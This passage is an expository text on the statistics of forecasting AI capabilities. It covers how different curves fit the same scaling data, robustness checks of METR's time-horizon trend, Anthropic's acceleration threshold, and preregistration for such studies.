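Other researchers could trace and correct the faults in the Chinchilla analysis. Forecasts can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake, because several curves can fit a few scores from a limited range of model sizes. Those curves are close together within that range but diverge beyond the largest model measured, where safety forecasts apply.

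### Three curves through five scores

Suppose a researcher gives a test of dangerous abilities to five models from one family. The score is the share of tasks a model completes, so it can't exceed 1. The models have 1, 3, 10, 30 and 70 billion parameters, and they score 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. She tries three curves, each with two coefficients, where x is the size in billions of parameters and y the score:

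- a power law, y = 0.100·x^0.301
- a line in the logarithm of size, y = 0.082 + 0.140·log₁₀ x
- a logistic curve, ln[y/(1 − y)] = −2.22 + 0.875·log₁₀ x

The logistic curve is an S shape that starts near 0, climbs most steeply at 0.5 and levels off towards 1. She fits each curve by least squares on the scale where that curve is a straight line.

| Parameters (billions) | Score | Power law | Line in log size | Logistic |
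|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.283 |
| 70 | 0.36 | 0.361 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| 1,000 | not tested | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | not tested | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

On a plot of score against the logarithm of size, the power law bends upwards. The logistic curve also bends upwards at first, because the middle of its S lies at about 350 billion parameters, well beyond the data. Between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the curves are all within about 0.02 of each other. At 1,000 billion they are up to 0.30 apart, and at 10,000 billion the power law predicts an impossible score. The line predicts negative scores below about 0.26 billion parameters.

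A developer might promise new safeguards for any model that scores 0.5. The power law predicts that score at 207 billion parameters, the logistic curve at 347 billion, and the line at 989 billion. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so the largest of these models would take about 23 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

The power law comes within 0.001 of every score, the logistic curve within 0.008 and the line within 0.022, so the fits are not exactly equal. How much the differences matter depends on the precision of the scores. If each model attempted 400 independent tasks, the standard error is 0.015 for the lowest score and 0.024 for the highest, and even the line never misses by more than 1.2 standard errors. With 10,000 tasks per model, the line would miss the smallest model's score by six standard errors, enough to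 reject the line, but the logistic curve would still be within two standard errors of every score. More tasks also wouldn't reduce the variation that comes from random seeds and training settings.

### Near-best fits of a single formula

Even with the formula fixed, quite different coefficients can fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed this with an artificial data set of ten training runs, spanning 10^17 to 10^21 arithmetic operations, with 2% noise. They fitted a power law with a floor, loss = E + A·C^−α, where C is compute, and found two sets of coefficients whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differ by a factor of 74.6.

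The predicted losses differ much less. All fits within 1% of the best predict a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at that scale. But the curves are nearly flat there, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in scale.

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed these data to be ambiguous, generating them from two power laws joined at a bend, with an exponent of 0.47 before it and 0.33 after it. A single power law with a floor can't reproduce the bend, so the fitted curve levels off toward a floor instead. At 300 times the compute, the true loss under the generating formula is about 0.045, far below the predictions of all the near-best fits. The range of those predictions, 0.12 to 0.24, reflects uncertainty about the parameters of one formula, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

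An ordinary optimiser returns one fit and gives no sign of the others. To bound them all, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method called branch and bound:

1. They rewrite the formula so that raising any coefficient never lowers a prediction for the runs in the data.
2. They take a "box", meaning a range of values for each coefficient. The lowest values together give the lowest prediction for each run, and the highest values give the highest.
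3. If a run's measured loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the remaining distance. Combining these unavoidable misses gives a minimum fitting error for the whole box.
4. If the minimum is too large for a near-best fit, they discard the box. Otherwise they split it in two and repeat.
5. To find the highest near-best forecast, they always take the box with the highest possible forecast next, and stop once that box contains only near-best fits. They find the lowest forecast in the same way.

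The result holds, up to a small tolerance, for every near-best fit within the limits they set for the coefficients. Computing each end of the range took under a minute with three coefficients. The Chinchilla law has five, and computing the range at the precision they needed required too much computation.

For four real data sets, with 81 to 149 runs each, they therefore used an ordinary search to find fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned, and recorded the most extreme forecasts at 300 times the largest compute. These forecasts differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the compute needed for a given loss. The full ranges may be wider, because an ordinary search can miss extreme fits. However, the standard procedure had not found the best fit on any of the four data sets, and requiring fits to match a better one would narrow the range. Poor optimisation therefore contributes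 to the real-data figures, along with true ambiguity, but not to the 74.6-fold gap.

None of these ranges includes the effect of noise, because Mlodozeniec and Frei treated each measured loss as exact. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single estimate, and proposes a method that also reports how uncertain the extrapolation is.

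### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Researchers often support a power law by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and reporting a high R² for a straight line. A high R² shows that the quantity changes steadily with size, which is true of many curves. If the five invented scores lay exactly on the logistic curve, a straight line on logarithmic axes would still have an R² of 0.998. If they lay exactly on the line in log size, the R² would be 0.96. Wu and Wei's power law for the Qwen2.5 family has an R² of 0.94, which alone could not identify the curve.

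Different curves can fit equally well because any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A common rule of thumb is to look for a roughly straight line over at least a factor of 100 on both axes. The invented sizes cover a factor of 70, but the scores cover only a factor of 3.6. The errors in Wu and Wei's Qwen2.5 fit cover a factor of about 3.

The rule comes from work mainly on distributions, such as how the number of earthquakes falls with their strength, and is hard to apply to shallow trends. With an exponent of 0.3, a score grows 100-fold only if model size grows more than four million-fold. A percentage that starts at 10% can't grow 100-fold. So a trend in a safety study can fail the rule and still follow a power law, but the straight line is then weak evidence for one.

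Formal tests for power-law distributions don't transfer to plots of model scores either. Such a plot contains separate measurements with errors, and Lin and Newberry (2023) explain in *Tunable Robustness in Power-Law Inference* that these vary differently from a sample from a distribution. They also found that small measurement errors can determine the tests' results. When they grouped data on wealth, earthquakes and wildfires into broad bins, so that small errors no longer mattered, the statistical conclusions reversed.

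### Evidence that can favour one curve

Information criteria compare curves by how well they fit, with a penalty for each coefficient. The best known, Akaike's, is

AIC = 2k − 2·ln(likelihood),

where k is the number of fitted coefficients and the likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower is better. The three invented curves have two coefficients each, so the penalties cancel.

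With so few points, the comparison between curves depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the researcher estimates the noise from the scatter around each curve, the power law's AIC is about 20 points better than the logistic curve's, a likelihood ratio of tens of thousands to one. That ratio overstates the evidence, because the scores happen to lie much closer to the power law than a test with 400 tasks could measure. If she instead uses the sampling error of such a test, the power law's advantage shrinks to 0.2 points over the logistic curve and about 3.5 points over the line, the latter a likelihood ratio of roughly six to one.

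Information criteria also count only the coefficients in the final formula, not the other formulas a researcher tried. *Predictable Scale* (2025) evaluated a wide range of combinations for two parts of its scaling law and kept the one with the smallest fitting error. The paper discloses this search, but it is still a researcher degree of freedom. Wu and Wei compared six formulas for how a probe improves with more labelled examples, and rejected the closest fit because it needed one more constant per model. Its typical error was 0.013, compared with 0.017 for the formula they kept.

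Testing the curves on larger models left out of the fit compares them more directly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a formula with three extra coefficients will automatically fit its own data better, and that a law's practical value lies in extrapolation. Leaving out runs at random doesn't test extrapolation, because the remaining runs usually include both smaller and larger models, so the researcher has to leave out the largest. In the invented example, the fifth model scored 0.36. When fitted to the first four, the power law predicts 0.36, the logistic curve 0.34 and the line 0.31. With a standard error of 0.024, this is some evidence against the line but hardly any against the logistic curve. A new model with 400 billion parameters would be far more informative, since the forecasts there are 0.61, 0.51 and 0.45 respectively.

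Wu and Wei also tested an alternative to their power law for safety probes, a straight line in log size. It predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 54% of cases, against 72% for the power law. The line was a weak competitor because they drew it through only the two largest models in each fit. The next model was also usually just two or three times larger. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tested its law on three runs with twice the compute of the largest in the fit. Success over such short distances is weak evidence of which curve holds at 300 times the compute.

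The known limits of a metric can rule out a curve, at least over part of its range. The invented power law passes 1, the highest possible score, at about 2,100 billion parameters, so it must fail by then and probably starts to fail earlier. Wu and Wei avoided this problem by fitting the error instead of the AUROC. A falling power law approaches zero error without crossing it, and theirs for Qwen2.5 predicts worse-than-chance performance only below about 4 million parameters. Fitting the error doesn't suit every data set. A power law fitted to the share of tasks that the five invented models fail misses by up to 0.028, more than any of the three original curves, and forecasts a score of 0.46 at 1,000 billion parameters.

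A limit also helps only if the researcher knows where it is. The logistic curve assumes that a good enough model could complete every task. If faults made 40% of the tasks impossible to complete, the ceiling would be 0.6. A logistic curve with that ceiling stays within 0.014 of the five scores, closer than the line, and forecasts 0.50 at 1,000 billion parameters instead of 0.60. Checking the hardest tasks for faults could therefore improve the forecast more than testing another small model. For quantities with an unknown floor, held-out data can help. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) found that a formula with a floor predicted held-out results consistently better than one without.

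Theory can supply a curve before anyone sees the data. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that the negative logarithm of an exact-match score follows a power law. Fitted to the invented scores, this curve is within 0.015 of every score and forecasts 0.53 at 1,000 billion parameters. It stays within the score's upper and lower limits, but it assumes that token errors are independent, which is unrealistic. For most behaviours that safety researchers measure, such as deception or compliance with harmful requests, no established theory specifies a curve.

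### Broken power laws

The power law, the line and the logistic curve each move in only one direction, so none of them can describe a trend that reverses. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f).

Here a is the value y approaches as x grows, if the curve keeps falling, and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at x = d. On logarithmic axes, the slope of y − a is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. A smaller f makes the break sharper. If the two slopes have opposite signs, the curve reverses direction.

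Each further break adds three constants: its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. With enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is not evidence for the formula. Even with one break, the formula has six constants, too many for the five invented scores to determine.

Caballero and colleagues therefore judged the formula by its predictions. They fitted it and four simpler formulas to results from smaller amounts of training data, then compared their predictions for the largest amounts. The broken law predicted best in 69% of 72 image-classification cases and 75% of 20 language cases. But on one image test, Caltech101, it predicted less accurately than a plain power law in five of six cases with one type of network.

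Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by setting aside the largest few points available for fitting and keeping the number that best predicts them. A study of five or ten models has few points to spare for this. They also found that results vary more between training runs when the horizontal axis is model size, as it is in most safety trends. On some tasks they could predict the largest of eight GPT-3 models from the other seven, but they concluded that forecasts on many other tasks would need considerably more models.

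Even unlimited data from before a sharp break may not reveal it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many training runs, and still needed data up to about 415 examples, almost exactly at the break.

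## Testing the time-horizon trend against other analysis choices

One of the most influential forecasts of AI progress extends a straight line through the lengths of tasks that successive models can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, first published the plot in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that newspapers have compared it to Moore's law and that it helped start a campaign to slow AI development. METR also published its data and code, so other researchers have been able to test how its analysis choices affect the result.

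### From task attempts to a doubling time

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates.

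Each AI model then attempts each task several times. In the first stage of the analysis, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results separately:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The fit determines two numbers, the 50% horizon h and the steepness β, which controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers, as h·(1/4)^(1/β), so it is not a separate measurement.

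In the second stage, METR fits a least-squares line to the horizons by release date:

log₂ h = a + b·date.

The doubling time is 1/b. Only the horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth over time, not a power law.

By default, METR and the research group Epoch AI fit the trend only to models that beat all earlier releases, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains. This suits a forecast of the frontier, but it selects models by the outcome, so a model is more likely to be included if its estimate is too high by chance. Estimates for recent models are also noisier, so this bias can raise the recent end of the trend line more than the early end.

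A second rule works in the opposite direction. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which follows METR's fitting rule, excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. METR considers such measurements unreliable with this set of tasks, and added a warning saying so on 8 May 2026, the day it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The reason is sound, but the rule can remove a model only for scoring too high, so it tends to flatten the fitted line if progress speeds up.

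The doubling time depends on the starting date. For the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223 days) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161 days). These imply growth of about 3.6 and 6.9 times a year, respectively. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the longer trend uses their old estimates (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

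METR updated the plot again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would be about tenfold growth a year.

### METR's review of its own estimates

In March 2026 METR published a review by the statistician Alexander Barry of how much its January suite's results depended on the analysis. The review followed the discovery that the fitting program had mistakenly included regularisation, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data fix the curve's height at those shorter lengths, and a shallower curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting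 the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to lower weak models' horizons, so the error also made the trend steeper.

The review focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours. Its estimate was the most sensitive to analysis choices because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The table shows how its 50% horizon changes under different choices.

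| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected logistic curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Results altered to perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and lengths adjusted | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row's thought experiment, a model that did better on easy tasks would, oddly, get a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Its published horizons imply a β of about 0.6, which gives a one-minute task a 1-in-50 chance of failure. With perfect scores on short tasks, β would rise to about 1, and the predicted chance of failure would be nearer 1 in 500. The fit heavily penalises a curve for failures it gives a very low probability, so even a few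 failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. A shallow curve also declines slowly over long tasks and reaches 50% later. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to correct the curve at that end.

The 80% horizon moves the other way. In the thought experiment it nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

METR tried eleven alternatives to its curve. Some used the same steepness for all models, some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and some followed the data without a fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the time-horizon estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The estimates for most other models varied less.

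METR tested versions of its curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The version with a shared steepness predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% less than METR's standard curve. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed its advantage on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. These results are a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

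Most of the alternative analysis choices give estimates within the published intervals, mainly because those intervals are so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR calculates such intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so they reflect which tasks were in the suite but not the choice of curve. Combining several choices can move an estimate outside the interval. Leaving out public tasks, adjusting task lengths and making a small allowance for failures on easy tasks gives an estimate of 5 hours 9 minutes for Opus 4.6, just below the lower limit.

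### Few tasks where they matter most

METR has published 34 of the suite's 228 tasks. Excluding those 34 changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 40% drop is equivalent to about three months of progress.

Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks, all public. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Excluding public tasks is easier to defend than dropping a task family that misses the trend, because whether a task is public doesn't depend on the scores. But the exclusion also removes a kind of work this model seems unusually good at, which could lower the horizon even if the model had memorised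 nothing.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, acknowledged in a January 2026 note for METR that the suite lacked tasks of more than two hours for testing future models. These tasks determine where a frontier model's curve crosses 50%, and their lengths are the least certain. A statistician who works with METR estimated that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, and that the rest had only estimated lengths.

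In METR's review, 80% of the estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the measured time, among tasks that had both. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its length was overestimated. Similarly, the lowest of the eight family slopes is probably too low, because a family is more likely to rank lowest if its slope was underestimated.

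To gauge the effect of errors in the task lengths, METR added more random error, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no error. This suggests that, with the standard curve, removing the errors would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. But the extrapolation is uncertain. In the simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contain had effects ranging from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon.

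Other choices about human times would lengthen the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28–47%. An error in human times as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

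Running the models more often on the same tasks would not help much, because repeated attempts add much less information than attempts at new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model either solved a task in every attempt or failed it every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

### Why the doubling time is more stable

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though individual horizons change so much. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged, as proportional errors in model size do in the Chinchilla law. The task lengths also span a factor of about 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or even four is comparatively small.

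Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

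Their curve predicted left-out results better than METR's and substantially changed the horizons of six models between 2 and 15 minutes. But they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly and rescaled them to match METR's horizons, the two agreed almost exactly (R² = 0.996).

The evidence for rapid growth on this kind of task is therefore strong, but models may not improve as fast at other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's.

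### Has growth accelerated?

A change in the growth rate is harder to establish because the estimate depends on fewer models and on the longest tasks. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of long tasks, it may also have misjudged the 2025 acceleration.

An error in the last model's horizon changes a one-year trend much more than a six-year trend. At 196 days per doubling, horizons double about 11 times in six years. If the last model's horizon is overestimated by a factor of two, the true number of doublings is about 10, and the doubling time rises only to 215 days. At 131 days per doubling, horizons double about 2.8 times in one year. The same error would reduce that to 1.8, for a doubling time of 204 days, and the acceleration would disappear.

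Epoch AI nevertheless found strong evidence that progress has sped up. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, including METR's horizons, and tested how well each curve predicted later models. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, was about two to three times as steep. These conclusions held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from three developers.

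Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate for the acceleration, because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The fourth measure used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts to submit working code. It showed no acceleration, though it included only about a year of models from before the change.

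Later results also favour the faster trend. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the figure reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but the trend since 2019 appears to have been too slow by a factor of about two.

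### Four curves and a horizon of 125 years

Some forecasters want to know when AI can do tasks that would take a person decades or more. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) asked when models would reach a horizon of 125 years, a figure taken from a forecast of when AI could automate programming. Even at 2,000 working hours per year, that is 13 doublings beyond the longest task in METR's suite.

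Moss replaced METR's two stages with a single Bayesian analysis that jointly estimated task difficulty, model ability and the growth of ability over time. Unlike METR's analysis, it allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four growth curves. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them.

| Growth of ability over time | Average date for a 1-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
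|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | |

Among the curves that keep rising, the average predicted dates are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. Each interval assumes that its curve is right, and Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact. The thousands of attempts in the data don't increase the number of models used to fit the trend.

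A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older models, but the four scores were even closer together, within about three points. The longer record also showed a bend in the trend that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. None of the four curves allows for one, so their similar scores do not mean that any of them describes the whole period well.

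METR rejects a curve that levels off because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same horizons, minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. An error of an hour then counts the same for every model, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determine the fit. The November update shows no levelling off so far, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling at a much longer horizon.

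Moss also argued that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold, because a few very hard tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. METR's staff replied that their curve already accounts for much of this variation, since it uses the results of all the tasks at each length. For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. The statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. A safety rule based on an 80% horizon would therefore have to specify the analysis as well as the number of hours.

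### A fitted slope in a risk decision

Anthropic has used a different capability trend in its risk assessments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or be expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

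Anthropic measures the speed of AI progress with AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes a two-piece linear fit to the scores over time. The acceleration is the slope of the later piece divided by the slope of the earlier one. The analyst must either choose where the first piece ends or estimate that point from the data.

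Anthropic's line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, lay 5.8 points above that line. If the second piece starts on the old line d years before Mythos Preview and runs straight to it, its slope is 13.6 + 5.8/d points a year.

| Breakpoint before Mythos Preview | New slope (points per year) | Ratio to old slope |
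|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 36.8 | 2.7 |

This calculation is cruder than Anthropic's because it ignores any other models after the breakpoint. But it shows that a single model can put the ratio above or below two. The ratio passes two when the breakpoint is about five months before the model's release.

The next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old line. The slope calculation excluded it because Mythos Preview had come out earlier and scored higher. Counting only record-setting models is reasonable for measuring the best available capability, but it means a later model that falls back to the old trend can't lower the estimated acceleration.

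*Over eight months of progress in two* discusses whether the jump came from an unusually large model, in which case progress might slow down again, or from Anthropic optimising for its internal benchmarks. When only one model lies above the line, choosing a different breakpoint cannot distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of slope.

More models were available by autumn, and METR investigated the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate. Adding unreleased models made that explanation untenable and raised the estimated speedup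 to about 1.9 times, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

Even then, the ratio depended on the form of the fit. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. That fit still shows acceleration, but less than a doubling. The ratio also depends on the comparison period, because a slower period makes the same recent progress look like a larger acceleration. Cotra describes the period as the twelve months before October 2025, Mowshowitz has it starting in March 2024, and the policy calls for the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

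Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.3 to 3 can't settle that disagreement. METR also used evidence other than the slope, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outside researchers can test other breakpoints and sets of models on the published graph, but they can't check the rest of the case.

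## Preregistration, multiple-analysis reporting and prediction tests

Outsiders tested the analysis choices behind METR's trend, but researchers can also test their own. They can write down the analysis before they see any results, report every reasonable analysis instead of one, or publish a forecast that results from later models may contradict.

### A plan written before the results

Preregistration means putting a dated record of hypotheses, exclusions and analyses in a public registry before the results are known. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan and see which choices came later. In Gelman and Loken's terms, the planned choices do not depend on the data, so the p-values of the planned analyses have their usual meaning.

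A plan for a larger version of the Alder and Birch study might look like this:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within a family, larger chat models help with a larger share of harmful requests. |
| Models | All chat models of 1 to 100 billion parameters in six named families, each with at least four sizes. |
| Results already seen | Pilot scores for two models from a seventh family, which is not in the study. |
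| Metric | Share of 500 fixed requests that the model helps with, using the developer's chat template. A named grading model judges the answers with a fixed prompt. |
| Garbled answers | Rerun once, then leave out of the share and report how many there were. |
| Contamination | Before scoring, give each model the first half of every request to continue. Flag models that reproduce over 5% of the endings word for word. Keep them in the main fit and report a second fit without them. |
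| Primary curve | Power law with one shared slope and an intercept for each family. Leave-one-family-out standard error. |
| Rival curves | A straight line in log size and a logistic curve. Fit all three without each family's largest model, then compare their predictions for it. |
| Against the claim | The 95% interval for the slope includes zero, or larger models help less often in at least two families. |
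| Against the power law | A rival predicts the largest models better. |

The contamination rule is blind in the sense André recommended, because the researcher applies it before she has any scores. If Chaudhary and colleagues had registered such a rule, Qwen2.5 would have stayed in their main fit whatever its scores were. The plan has six families because the wild cluster bootstrap can't produce a p-value below 0.05 with fewer.

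Preregistration can't fix a flawed study design. Registering this plan would not separate the effect of model size from that of distillation. It also would not show that the 500 requests resemble real misuse or that the six model families resemble future ones.

Forecasters also need to settle some choices after they have started fitting. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering in two phases to handle this. Before fitting anything, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the metric and how she will set aside test data. She can then try different models on the rest of the data. Before opening the test data, she registers the final model and any changes to the first plan. In a scaling study, the test data could be the largest model in each family.

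Predictions of how widely a social media post will spread illustrate the need for the first phase. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, mostly because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data has an R² of about 0.35. A researcher who tried both could report only the first and present it as a success.

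### Registered reports and the evidence from other fields

With ordinary preregistration, a journal can still reject a study because its results are dull, and the researcher can leave it unpublished. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and methods before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, if the researcher follows the approved plan. Similarly, organisers of workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed proposals before the experiments were run in 2020 and 2021.

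In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers' choosing registered reports for riskier hypotheses may partly explain the gap. In medicine, Kaplan and Irvin examined large, publicly funded American trials of heart disease treatment and prevention. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when registering that outcome in advance became standard, 2 of 25 did. Other changes over the same period may also have contributed to the drop.

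The evidence for preregistration without advance acceptance is more mixed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) summarises early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. But van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration and found no difference in the share of positive results or the size of effects. The preregistered studies had larger samples. Advance acceptance may therefore matter more than the plan itself, although none of these comparisons assigned studies to a format at random.

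### Vague plans, deviations and exploration

A common complaint is that preregistration plans are too vague to constrain anyone. Hofman and colleagues saw this when they watched six doctoral students in machine learning use their form. Several listed options they might try and had to be reminded to commit to one. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data, which would have made the final accuracy look better than it was. A more detailed form helps with vagueness, but the answers about test data suggest that some researchers also need training in why the plan matters.

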